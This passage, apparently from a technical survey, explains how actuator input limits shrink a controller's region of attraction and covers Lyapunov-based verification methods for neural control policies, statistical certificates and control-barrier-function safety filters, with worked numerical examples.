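The effective gain explains most of this. Suppose the actuator delivers a fixed fraction κ of the command. For λ = −29.1, the loop is stable at κ = 1 and at κ = 0, where the policy has no effect, but the standard stability test for a cubic polynomial shows that it is unstable for κ between 0.9% and 3.3%. Commands roughly 30 to 110 times the limit therefore put the loop in the unstable range. As the oscillation grows, κ falls below this range and the plant's own damping stops the growth, so the oscillation settles at a fixed size. The unstable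 range first appears at λ of about −27.5, close to the −29.1 found in simulation.

Plants on the border between stable and unstable have no such damping. For a linear model of a submarine's depth, with eigenvalues 0, 0 and −0.005, Suárez and colleagues fixed two closed-loop eigenvalues and varied the third. The submarine returned to equilibrium from every starting state while the third was between −0.076 and 0. Below −0.076, some trajectories diverged.

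### Fuller's result on integrators in series

For some of these borderline plants, no choice of linear gains works from every state. An *integrator* is a variable whose rate of change is set directly by another quantity, as position is by velocity. In a chain of three, the input sets the rate of change of the acceleration, so x‴ = u. A bounded input can bring this plant to rest from any state. But Fuller showed in 1969, as Wang, Saberi and colleagues recount in *Simultaneous external and internal stabilization of linear systems with input saturation*, that with three or more integrators this takes a nonlinear policy, because a linear policy cut off at the input limit always fails from some states.

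The effective gain again suggests the reason. Let u = −k₁x − k₂x′ − k₃x″, and let the actuator deliver a fraction κ of it. The loop is stable only if

κ > k₁/(k₂k₃).

If the designer puts all three eigenvalues at −1, the gains are 1, 3 and 3, and κ must exceed 1/9 for the loop to be stable. κ falls below 1/9 when the command is more than nine times the limit, and a large enough state will always produce such a command. Smaller gains only mean that the state must be larger before this happens. With two integrators the loop is stable for every positive κ, which is why a saturated linear policy can work there.

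The bounded policies of Sussmann and colleagues avoid this problem by saturating parts of the command separately, inside the policy. As the state grows, the ratios between the parts change, instead of every part shrinking by the same factor.

### Integrator windup

Many industrial controllers contain an integrator of their own. A *PID controller* sums terms proportional to the error, its integral over time and its derivative. The integral term removes steady errors, such as the sag of a rod that carries an unexpected load. But it can also cause *windup*, in which a persistent error keeps increasing the integral while the actuator is saturated, even though the extra command has no effect.

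Suppose the input limit is 1, the integral gain is 1, and an error of 0.5 lasts for ten seconds. The integral then contributes 5 to the command. When the error changes sign, the actuator keeps pushing at full strength in the old direction until the integral has fallen most of the way back. On an unstable plant, the resulting overshoot can carry the state out of the region of attraction. The same plant state may therefore lead to different outcomes depending on the value of the integral, so the region has to include the integral as a state variable.

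Anti-windup schemes stop or reverse the integration while the actuator is at its limit. In *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026), a PID controller spent 14.5% of a one-minute run at the actuator limits, mostly during sudden changes and reversals of direction. The ordinary stability analysis does not hold during those periods, and an anti-windup scheme is difficult to include in the proof. The study's neural controller passes its command through a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off smoothly, and never reached the limits. Its stability proof includes the tanh, so it covers the whole run. Bounding the command this way makes the policy easier to analyse but does not increase what the actuator can do.

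### Clipping a trained policy afterwards

An engineer can train a policy without an input limit and clip its commands at run time, or include the limit in training. Clipping has no effect when the commands are within the limit, but at larger states it changes the closed loop that training produced.

*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. One policy learned to run without a limit on motor torque, and the simulator then clipped its commands to what real motors can deliver. At 4 m/s and above, performance dropped, and the loss grew with speed. Below 3 m/s, the commands were within the limits and performance did not change, so a test at walking pace would not have revealed the problem.

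*Neural Identification for Control* (2020) measured the region of attraction directly. Its networks were trained with bounded inputs, and imposing a tighter bound at evaluation shrank the region. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a tighter bound can also shrink the null controllable region. One would have to retrain the policy under the tighter bound to separate the unavoidable loss from the loss due to the policy.

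Training under the limit does not always help much. In *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023), a network with memory corrects the commands of a flight controller. One version trained in a simulation that included the limits and received a signal whenever the control surfaces reached their maximum rate. Its corrections were smoother, but the aircraft followed its commanded motion about as well as with the original version. The test did not measure how far the aircraft could stray and still recover.

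### What saturation does to training

Including the limit in training makes learning harder. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy by following a gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if the policy's commands changed slightly. Beyond the limit, a slight change in the command does not change the delivered input, so this gradient is zero. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the learner cannot distinguish between two commands that the actuator cuts to the same value. The learner gets no useful information until it tries a command within the limits.

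Many algorithms draw commands at random around a mean and make the better-rewarded ones more likely. According to *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018), these algorithms usually clip the drawn command but compute the gradient as if they had not. Fujita and Maeda use the known limits to compute a gradient estimate that is still correct on average and varies less from sample to sample. Putting the clipped command into the usual formula is worse because it biases the estimate, as *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) notes. That paper uses "action windup" for the trouble that arises when a policy's commands exceed the limits during learning.

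A tanh at the output replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve and guarantees that every command stays within the limit. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the study with the levitated iron ball, enforces its limit this way. A penalty for large commands would only discourage violations at the states encountered in training.

The slope of the tanh curve is 1 − tanh²(v), where v is the network's raw output. At v = 3 the command is 99.5% of the limit and the slope is only 1%. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reported a slope below 5% for 46.4% of the samples from a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that applies tanh to random commands. A slope that low corresponds to commands above about 97% of the limit. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) offers one remedy, which is to clip the raw output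 before the tanh so that it cannot drift far along the flat part of the curve. Clipping followed by tanh worked slightly better than clipping alone.

A small gradient is a problem when the policy applies full input in the wrong direction, but not when full input is correct, as it often is near the edge of the null controllable region. The fast policy for the plant with eigenvalues 2 and 3 commanded −9.4 at a state where it should have braked. Halving its gains would change that command to −4.7, but the actuator would still deliver −1. Training therefore gets the least guidance at the large states where such a mistake makes recovery impossible.

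### A safe set with and without an input limit

Input limits also matter when engineers compute a safe set first and derive the policy from it. *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (Liang and Lo, 2022) does this for a jet engine model with two state variables that describe air flow and pressure. Given a region of forbidden states, the method searches for a polygon of allowed states that the engine never has to leave. It requires that, at each of 200 sampled states, at least one permitted input keeps the engine from crossing the polygon's edges.

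With unlimited input, this requirement hardly restricts the safe set, because a large enough input can nearly always meet it. Limiting inputs to ±9 made the safe set significantly smaller. The states this limit excluded are outside the forbidden region, but the engine may still enter that region from them, even under the strongest allowed input.

The study shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because Liang and Lo give no areas. They name a third case, in which the input is zero, but show pictures only for the other two. They checked the requirement only at the sampled states and left a proof for the states in between to future work.

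### How much larger a better-trained policy's region can be

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, do report areas, for several plants and input limits. Their method rests on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. For each starting state x, add up the distance from the operating point along the whole trajectory, raised to some power p, and define

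W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a is a positive constant and the integral runs over all future time. If the state returns fast enough for the total to be finite, W is below 1. If it never returns, the total is infinite and W is 1. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W is below 1, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may prove only part of it.

In the first stage, one network learns the policy, using a tanh to enforce the input limit, and another learns to approximate W. Training uses states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and the training region grows to include states that successful trajectories pass through. In the second stage, the algorithm searches for states where the Lyapunov condition fails and trains the networks on them. A separate program then verifies the result.

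Earlier methods trained inside a fixed box, which could limit the region's size. Their training also favored shrinking the region to almost nothing, because a network can then satisfy the Lyapunov condition trivially. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) describes this problem and adds a term to the training objective that rewards a larger region.

The table gives the mean verified area for two plants and includes an earlier method by Yang and colleagues as a further comparison. The pendulum's maximum motor torque is either 8.15 or 1.02 times mgl. The steering task is to keep a vehicle on a circular path, and its higher limit is 1.68 times the lower one.

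| Method | Pendulum, 8.15mgl | Pendulum, 1.02mgl | Steering, higher limit | Steering, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 71 | 217 | 24 | 15 |
| *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | 488 | 306 | 15 | 13 |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | 2,947 | 1,169 | 122 | 74 |

For the same motor, the verified area can differ about 40-fold between methods. An even older method verified an area of 61 with the strong pendulum motor and 9 with the higher steering limit. With the weak motor, the two-stage method succeeded in all five training runs, compared with 60% of runs for Yang and colleagues' method and 40% for the 2024 method.

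None of the pendulum areas is close to a physical limit. Both motors can overcome gravity at every angle, so a perfect policy could recover the rod from any angle and speed if the rod is allowed to turn over several times. Yang and colleagues' results also show this, since their method's area is three times larger for the weak motor than for the strong one. A policy that works with the weak motor would work equally well with the strong one, so the smaller area must come from the training or the proof.

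Among the plants with formally verified regions, the gap was widest for a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables and a force limit of 30 newtons. Li, Zhong and colleagues verified a mean volume of 306. The 2024 method reached 0.93 in its one successful run out of five, and the older method reached 0.021. The comparisons are not exact, because the earlier methods work in discrete time and the two-stage method works in continuous time. The gap was wider for two aircraft with six state variables. For one of them, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the two-stage method's region was about 150,000 times larger than the previous best. But Li, Zhong and colleagues could check the full regions for these aircraft only by searching for counterexamples and simulating trajectories.

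A verified area depends on the Lyapunov function as well as on the policy. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, from November 2026, uses a discrete-time pendulum with a torque limit of 6.0 newton-metres (8.15mgl). Its policies are all networks of the same size and were first trained to imitate an LQR policy, but each was then trained together with a different type of Lyapunov function. The mean verified area ranged from 112 to 821. Because the policy and the Lyapunov function changed together in training, it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference comes from better control and how much from a better proof.

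## How can a safe region be computed and verified?

All the verified areas in the last comparison came from the same kind of procedure. The engineer proposes a Lyapunov function V for the closed loop, proves that V decreases on some domain around the operating point, and keeps the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the domain.

The simplest candidate for V is a quadratic function computed from the linearised loop. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the total future cost that a reinforcement learner assigns to each state, which falls at every step by that step's cost. V can also be a neural network trained together with the policy, as in the two-stage method. To save time, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) runs the slow proof only when a fast search finds no more states where V fails to decrease.

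### A worked certificate

Take the plant x′ = x + u again, with the policy u = −2x cut off at ±1, and try V = x². Its rate of change is V′ = 2x·x′. While |x| is at most 0.5, the command is within the limit, so x′ = −x and

V′ = −2x².

Beyond 0.5 the actuator delivers only its maximum, and

V′ = −2|x|(1 − |x|).

Both expressions are negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1, so every sublevel set inside |x| < 1 is invariant, and every state in it returns to zero. No policy can recover a state outside this range, so no other certificate could cover a larger region.

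Suppose the true growth rate is 1.2 instead of 1. At x = 0.9 the actuator still pushes inwards at full strength, but x′ = 1.08 − 1 = 0.08, so the state moves outwards. The limit is now 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A certificate for |x| ≤ 0.95 is correct for the original model but includes states from which the real plant diverges.

A disturbance has a similar effect. An outward push of 0.2 lowers the original plant's limit from 1 to 0.8. An unknown push of up to that size can also balance the policy's correction at |x| = 0.2, so V is certain to decrease only when |x| is between 0.2 and 0.8. The state therefore returns to the neighbourhood of zero but may never settle at zero. With both errors, the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.67.

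The engineer can allow for such errors by proving the decrease for a range of plants, as in Tedrake's cubic example, though this gives a smaller region. Using a smaller sublevel set of the original certificate can also help. For instance, the set |x| ≤ 0.7 remains invariant under either error alone, but not under both together.

### Why decrease on a box does not make the box safe

In one dimension, the sublevel sets of x² can fill the whole domain. With more state variables they usually cannot. Consider a weight on a damped spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

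x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂.

The function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² changes at the rate −x₁² − x₂², so it decreases everywhere except at the origin. Suppose the engineer has checked this only on the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. A weight that starts at (1, 1) is on the edge and moving outwards, so it leaves the box at once. V can still fall as the weight leaves, because it starts at 3.5 and is as low as 0.83 elsewhere on the edge.

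Leaving the box is harmless here because the same equations hold outside it. If the engineer had no reliable model outside the box, the proof would not apply after a state leaves. The largest sublevel set inside the box is the ellipse V ≤ 0.83, which covers 59% of the box. No state that starts in this ellipse can leave it.

In discrete time, a state can also jump across the edge in a single step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* therefore surrounds the box with a shell wide enough to contain every state outside the box that can be reached from it in one step. The level must be lower than the smallest value of V in the shell, so that a state in the box below that level cannot leave the box. For the pendulum, the initial box extended to 12 radians and 12 radians per second in each direction, an area of 576. The safe regions had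 mean areas of only 25 to 132, depending on the type of Lyapunov function.

### Grid points and Lipschitz bounds

Checking a finite set of test points can prove that V′ is negative at every state if there is a limit on how fast V′ changes between them. This limit is called a *Lipschitz constant*. If V′ has Lipschitz constant L and every state is within a distance τ of a test point, it is enough to show that V′ < −Lτ at each test point.

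In the one-dimensional example, L = 2 for |x| ≤ 1. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 puts every state within 0.05 of a grid point, so V′ must be below −2 × 0.05 = −0.1 at the grid points. The points from 0.3 to 0.9 pass, which proves that V decreases at every state between 0.25 and 0.95. A grid ten times finer extends this range to between 0.075 and 0.995.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a discrete-time version for a plant known only through a statistical model. At each grid point x in the sublevel set, they require

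uₙ(x) < V(x) − L_ΔV·τ, where L_ΔV = L_V·L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V.

Here uₙ(x) is the model's upper confidence bound on V after one step, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the plant and the policy. If the model's confidence intervals contain the true plant with probability at least 1 − δ, the region is safe with at least that probability.

The margin is often larger than necessary because the formula multiplies the steepest slope of each function, and these slopes may occur at different states. The number of grid points is a greater problem. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points, a pendulum on a cart needs 100 million, and a system with six state variables needs a trillion.

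### Quadratic constraints

A neural network can be hard to analyse because it combines many curved functions. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each curve with a pair of straight lines that enclose it. For example, if the input v to a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.76v and v. The inequality

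(output − 0.76v)(v − output) ≥ 0

expresses this. Because the inequality is quadratic, it fits into a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program searches for a quadratic V that decreases for every function between the lines. It also checks that the resulting ellipsoid lies inside the range where the lines enclose the curve.

The same method handles the input limit. If the policy never commands more than ū, the fraction of the command that the actuator delivers is between u_max/ū and 1. This fraction is the effective gain again, but the proof now covers every value in that range, even if the fraction changes at every step.

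Yin and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum whose motor could deliver 95% of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. The policy was a tanh network with two layers of 32 units, and the proof covered an ellipse of states within 42° of upright. They also analysed a car with four state variables whose steering could deviate from the command by up to 10%. Adding constraints that link each unit's outputs at successive steps made the volume of the car's verified ellipsoid about 1.9 times as large. (The two published figures are proportional to the square of the volume.) The constraints added 64 variables to the analysis, one for each unit, and made the computation longer.

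### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver can check whether any state in the domain has V′ ≥ 0. If none does, the decrease condition holds everywhere in the domain. Several of the recent methods use the solver dReal, which works with intervals instead of single numbers.

In the worked example, V′ = 2x(x − 1). For x between 0.6 and 0.7, the factor 2x lies between 1.2 and 1.4, and x − 1 lies between −0.4 and −0.3, so V′ must lie between −0.56 and −0.36. This single calculation proves that V′ is negative at every state in the interval. Between 0.9 and 1, the same calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0, which doesn't prove that V′ is negative, so the solver splits the interval and tries each part again. If a part still fails when it reaches a set width, the solver stops splitting and reports a possible violation, which may be a false alarm. If the solver reports no violation, the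 condition holds at every state it checked.

Interval calculations can handle sines and tanh units, which many algebraic methods cannot. But they treat quantities that depend on each other as if they could vary separately, so the computed ranges widen as they pass through a network, and the solver has to split the domain into more and smaller boxes. The solver also needs a bounded domain because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* notes, no algorithm can decide every question of this type over an unbounded space when the formulas include sines or tanh.

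### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A ReLU unit has two modes, so a variable that can be only 0 or 1 can record which mode it is in. Linear inequalities can then describe the unit exactly. An optimisation problem that contains such variables is a *mixed-integer program*.

Wu and colleagues use these programs to check policies and Lyapunov functions that are both ReLU networks. They divide the domain into cells and bound the plant's nonlinear terms above and below by linear functions in each cell. The solver then finds the largest possible change in V over one step. If this is negative, V decreases throughout the cell. Loose bounds can make the solver reject a good cell but never accept a bad one. This was the first automated method to produce provably stable policies for a pendulum on a cart and for a drone moving in a vertical plane.

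In the worst case, each ReLU unit doubles the number of combinations of modes to consider. A unit that stays in one mode throughout a cell needs no 0-or-1 variable, so smaller cells make each program easier to solve but increase the number of programs.

Specialised neural-network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN carry linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box of states or fixes the mode of an undecided unit, and computes new bounds for each case. It drops the cases it has proved and continues with the others, a strategy called *branch and bound*. Mixed-integer solvers also branch, but the specialised verifiers exploit the network's structure and can handle larger networks. The two-stage method of Li, Zhong and colleagues, which produces much larger verified regions, relies on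 this type of verifier.

### The difficulty near the operating point

None of these numerical checks works well near the origin. V′ is zero there and almost zero nearby, so it can't stay below zero by a fixed margin. In the grid example, making the spacing ten times finer reduced the unproved interval only from 0.25 to 0.075. Interval calculations also fail there, because any box that touches the origin gives a range that includes zero.

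Wu and colleagues exclude a small box around the origin and prove a weaker result. Outside the box, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ζ per step, so a state that starts at x₀ reaches the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave the box again, but the Lipschitz constants limit how far it can go, so it stays within a slightly larger set. The engineer can shrink this set by choosing a smaller box. The result guarantees that the state returns close to the operating point, but not that it converges to it. The structured-network results have the same limitation.

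The August 2026 study of learning from data uses a second Lyapunov function inside the excluded ball, a quadratic one for the linearised loop. This function decreases wherever the linear part of the motion outweighs the curvature. For the levitated iron ball, with each variable scaled to run from −1 to 1, dReal checked all states more than 0.04 from the operating point. The linear argument covered states up to 0.062 from that point, so the two regions overlap. However, the study used the largest curvature found at a dense set of sampled points as its bound. The true maximum could be higher, so this step is not a full proof.

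Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, close this gap by also checking the curvature condition with dReal. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, do not need a second function. Their V is the square of a network's output plus a quadratic term, chosen so that V matches a Lyapunov function of the linearised plant near the origin. The network's weights and the plant's curvature then give a radius within which V is guaranteed to decrease, and dReal checks the rest of the region.

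### Region sizes and run times in recent work

The November 2026 study of structured networks reports areas and run times. It tested several kinds of Lyapunov function on two plants with two state variables each, the pendulum with the 6.0 newton-metre motor and a vehicle following a circular path. One kind, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz network*, keeps V between two multiples of the squared distance from the origin, so V is positive by construction and only its decrease has to be proved. The table gives means over five runs on a desktop processor. "First" is the area inside the training box, and "final" is the area after the program had checked successive rings around the box.

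| Lyapunov function | Pendulum: first, final | Time | Vehicle: first, final | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz network | 132, 821 | 259 s | 13.6, 24.2 | 156 s |
| Convex network | 50, 256 | 239 s | 8.7, 13.0 | 107 s |
| Ordinary network | 40, 194 | 243 s | 9.8, 16.0 | 135 s |
| Quadratic function | 60, 324 | 159 s | 12.1, 55.8 | 73 s |

The structured network gave the largest region for the pendulum, but the quadratic function did best on the vehicle and took less than half as long. Its decrease condition also held much farther outside the training box. A more flexible V is therefore not always better, particularly outside the states it was trained on.

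The limits on the structured network's slope also affect the region's shape and size. In single runs on the pendulum, the verified area fell from 1,511 to 232 as the upper limit rose from 1 to 16, with the lower limit fixed at 0.5. Tight limits keep the sublevel sets nearly round, and a round set fills more of a square box than a long, thin set does. But limits that are too tight can prevent training from finding a valid V.

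These networks are small, with about 340 parameters in V and 177 in the policy. Even so, one of the five pendulum runs with another type of convex network failed to verify the training box within 15 minutes.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* covers plants with two and three state variables. For the levitated ball, 50 measurements were enough to identify the model because the study assumed noise-free data and known types of terms in the equations. The policy had to hold the ball 7 mm from the magnet while correcting the voltage by at most 2 volts. The policy's final tanh enforces this limit, so the proof includes saturation without a separate check. The search for counterexamples used a particle swarm as well as gradients, to get past the flat parts of the tanh. dReal verified that V decreases for gaps within 1.5 mm of the target and for corresponding ranges of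 magnetic flux and momentum. The safe region is a sublevel set of V inside this box. The study doesn't give the region's volume or the run time, so its efficiency is hard to compare with the mixed-integer method's.

### Cost in high dimensions

These methods may work only for small plants. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, gave several methods ten minutes each on stable linear plants of increasing size. Satisfiability solvers handled only two state variables with two kinds of network, and ten with a simpler kind. *Sum-of-squares programming*, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, handled up to 20 state variables. Its matrices have a row for each product of variables up to a chosen degree, so at degree two they have 231 rows with 20 variables and 125,751 rows with 500.

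Zanotta and colleagues propose a statistical certificate instead, which they applied to a plant with 500 variables within the same ten minutes. They start many random searches in the domain, outside a small inner set already proved safe. Each search climbs towards states with a higher V′, with random noise to keep it from getting stuck. They divide the results into blocks and record the largest V′ in each. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. If V′ has a single isolated peak and the samples follow the right distribution, the maxima approach a distribution with a finite upper end at

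μ − σ/ξ,

where μ is its location, σ its scale and ξ a negative number that describes its shape. This upper end estimates the highest V′ in the domain. The method accepts the region if an upper confidence bound on the estimate is below zero and the fitted distribution passes a test.

The 500-variable test shows that the procedure is fast, but not that it solves a difficult control problem. The plant was linear and stable, so its region of attraction was the whole state space. An engineer could have proved this by solving one matrix equation, which takes seconds at that size.

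The estimate is also more sensitive to error when the plant has many state variables. Zanotta and colleagues show that ξ = −p/N for a plant with N state variables, where p describes how V′ falls away from its peak and is 2 for an ordinary rounded peak. With p = 2, the upper end is at μ + σ for two variables and at μ + 250σ for 500, where a small error in ξ moves it a long way.

### What a statistical certificate does not exclude

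A statistical certificate does not rule out a small set of bad states that every search missed. In ten dimensions, a cube whose side is 1% of the domain's width occupies 10⁻²⁰ of the domain's volume. The searches climb towards high V′, so they can do much better than uniform sampling, but they have no slope to follow towards a narrow peak surrounded by low values. A test of the fitted distribution cannot reveal such a peak either, because the test uses only the samples that the searches found.

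The theory also excludes flat ridges and plateaus, and it assumes that the searches have reached their long-run distribution. Zanotta and colleagues state that no finite run can confirm this without further analysis of the particular plant, so they call the result a conditional certificate. If the assumptions hold, the 99.99% confidence level in the 500-variable test applies to the estimate of the highest V′, not to the share of starting states that recover.

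Berkenkamp and colleagues' probability is instead the chance that the learned model's error bounds contain the true plant. If they do, every state in the region recovers.

Su and colleagues calculate the chance that a particular starting state recovers while random disturbances act on the plant. They require V to decrease on average inside the sublevel set V < c. The average of V can then never exceed its starting value V(x₀). If the state reached the edge with probability q, this average would be at least qc, so q is at most V(x₀)/c. The state therefore stays inside and converges with probability at least

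1 − V(x₀)/c.

This guarantees nothing at the edge. With a quadratic V, a 99% guarantee covers only states within a tenth of the distance from the operating point to the edge. The actual chances may be much better. In 10,000 simulations of a two-variable oscillator from a point outside the noise-free region of attraction, more than 10% of runs still converged. The result also requires the disturbance to vanish at the operating point, because a steady push, like the 0.2 in the worked example, would prevent convergence.

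### Conservative regions

A certified region can be small because the policy is poor, because the Lyapunov function V has the wrong shape, or because the check is too cautious. Zanotta and colleagues separated the last two causes using a two-variable oscillator that has no controller and a known region of attraction. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of that region. The statistical check certified 83% with the same V, but only 37% with a simpler one. Most of the shortfall with the simpler V therefore came from V rather than the check.

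One response is to reward larger regions during training, as the 2024 branch-and-bound method does. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos count the grid points inside a valid sublevel set and adjust the network to increase that number. On the same oscillator, the resulting region came close to the true one and was larger than those from quadratic functions. When dReal found violations, they lay on the border of the estimated region, so removing them shrank it only slightly. Another response is to extend the domain after training, as the ring-by-ring method does. That method stops at the first ring that fails, even if only a small part of the ring causes the failure.

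### Dependence on the model

A proof about a model does not automatically apply to the machine. The pendulum certificates from November 2026, for example, apply to a simulation with steps of 0.05 seconds, which updates the angle using only the angular velocity at the start of each step. In one step at full torque, the motor alone would change the angular velocity by 8 radians per second. This change would move the rod an additional 0.2 radians, or about 11°, which the simulation leaves out. Some states near the edge of the verified region might therefore behave differently on a real pendulum.

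*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* accounts for error in the model of a pendulum with no input limit, which was identified from 50 noisy measurements. It requires V to decrease for every model consistent with the data and a stated bound on the noise. dReal verified this condition outside a small ball for leans of up to 180° and speeds of up to 2 radians per second. More data made the proof harder because the bound on the total noise grew with the number of measurements, but the method still worked with 1,000.

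This protection covers errors in the coefficients but not missing terms. The engineer must list in advance every type of term the equations might contain. If the list left out friction, as Xu and Tran's linear model did, the proof would not cover the true pendulum.

### Dependence on full knowledge of the state

Most of these proofs also assume that the policy receives the exact state. Real sensors have errors, and a robot may measure its angles but have to estimate its velocities.

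In the worked example, an error of up to 0.1 in the measurement of x reduces accuracy but does not shrink the safe region. With an error e, the policy applies u = −2(x + e), still cut off at ±1. When x is between 0.6 and 1, the policy applies full inward input whatever the error, so the outer limit stays at 1. Near zero, the error acts like a disturbance of up to 0.2, and the state may not settle any closer to zero than that.

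Other plants may tolerate estimation errors less well, especially if the policy relies on an estimate that takes time to become accurate. A proof then has to treat the estimation errors as additional state variables. Estimating both of a pendulum's variables, for example, doubles the dimension from two to four, which increases the computation needed by every method that divides up the state space. Yang and colleagues' 2024 method, included in the earlier comparison of pendulum areas, has a version for policies that receive only sensor outputs. The August 2026 study leaves this case to future work.

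## How can a learned policy be kept inside a safe region while it runs?

A certificate for a closed loop covers only one policy, so an engineer who retrains the policy needs a new proof. Many learned policies are too large to verify. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant. Engineers can still run such a policy behind a *safety filter*, which checks each input the policy proposes and changes any that would take the state out of a safe set. Safety then depends on the set, the filter and the filter's model of the plant, so the policy can be any function.

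### A filter worked by hand

Take the plant

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1,

where x⁺ is the state one step later. This is a discrete-time relative of x′ = x + u, and the recoverable states are again those with |x| < 1.

Let the safe set be |x| ≤ 0.95. At each step, the filter applies the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies both |u| ≤ 1 and |1.1x + 0.1u| ≤ 0.95. Suppose x = 0.9 and the policy proposes u = 1. The next state would be 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09, from which no allowed input could bring the plant back. Staying in the set requires 0.99 + 0.1u ≤ 0.95, so the filter applies u = −0.4 and the state moves to 0.95. If the policy then proposes 1 again, the filter applies −0.95, which keeps the state at 0.95. If the policy had proposed −0.6 at x = 0.9, the filter would have applied it unchanged.

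The filter can always find an input because, from every state in the set, at least one allowed input keeps the next state in the set. Control engineers call such a set *control invariant*. A sublevel set proved invariant by the methods of the last section is control invariant, since the policy used in the proof gives such an input at every state in the set.

Suppose the designer chooses |x| ≤ 1.2, perhaps because there is a wall at 1.2, and ignores the input limit. At x = 1.2 the filter needs 1.32 + 0.1u ≤ 1.2, so u must be −1.2 or lower, which the actuator cannot deliver. Recovery becomes impossible well before that point: at x = 1.1, inputs between −1 and −0.1 still satisfy the filter's condition, but no sequence of allowed inputs can return the state to zero. From x = 1.05, the state moves outwards even under full inward input, and after 14 steps no allowed input keeps it within 1.2.

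### Control barrier functions

The filter in this example lets the state run up to the edge and then brakes hard. A *control barrier function* h can make it brake earlier. This function is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, so it measures the remaining margin. The filter chooses the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the input limit and

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − s)h(x),

where s is a number above 0 and at most 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction s per step.

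Setting h = 0.95 − |x| and s = 1 gives the filter already described. If the policy always proposes u = 1, that filter first intervenes at about x = 0.77. With s = 0.2, it first intervenes at x = 0.3, and at x = 0.9 it applies u = −0.8 instead of −0.4.

For a linear plant and a safe set with flat sides, choosing the input means solving a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a suitable h is harder. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, object that engineers have to construct h by hand. They also object that guaranteeing an allowed input at every state requires a control invariant set, which is hard to compute for nonlinear plants.

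For linear plants, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds h from a convex control invariant set around the origin. It defines h = 1 − γ(x), where γ(x) is the factor by which the set must be scaled for x to lie on its edge. In a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums, with ten state variables, computing an approximate set took about a second, whereas a classical method for the exact set had not finished after 24 hours. The filter then took 3.4 milliseconds per step. With a larger set that allows for disturbances, the filter can also return the state to the safe set after a push, because h is negative outside the safe set and the filter requires it to rise there.

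### Meeting barrier and actuator limits together

A plant often has several barriers but few actuators. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, gives an exact test for linear plants with one input. At any given state, each barrier condition has the form au ≥ b. If a is positive, this sets a lower limit of b/a on the input, and if a is negative, it sets an upper limit. Let u_low be the highest of the lower limits and u_high the lowest of the upper limits, counting the actuator's own limits in both cases. An input that satisfies all the conditions exists exactly when

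μ = u_high − u_low ≥ 0.

The filter then needs no optimisation program. It applies the proposed input if that input lies between the two limits. Otherwise, it applies the nearer limit. With several inputs, a computer can check the corresponding system of linear inequalities.

In the worked example, the allowed inputs at x = 0.9 run from −1 to −0.4, so μ = 0.6. At the edge of the badly chosen set, μ = −0.2. At x = 1.1 in that set, μ = 0.9 even though the state can no longer recover. The test therefore applies only to the current step, and Fikri notes that it does not prove the filter will have an allowed input later. Fikri also gives a condition that guarantees μ ≥ 0 throughout a chosen region, but the engineer must show separately that the state stays in that region.

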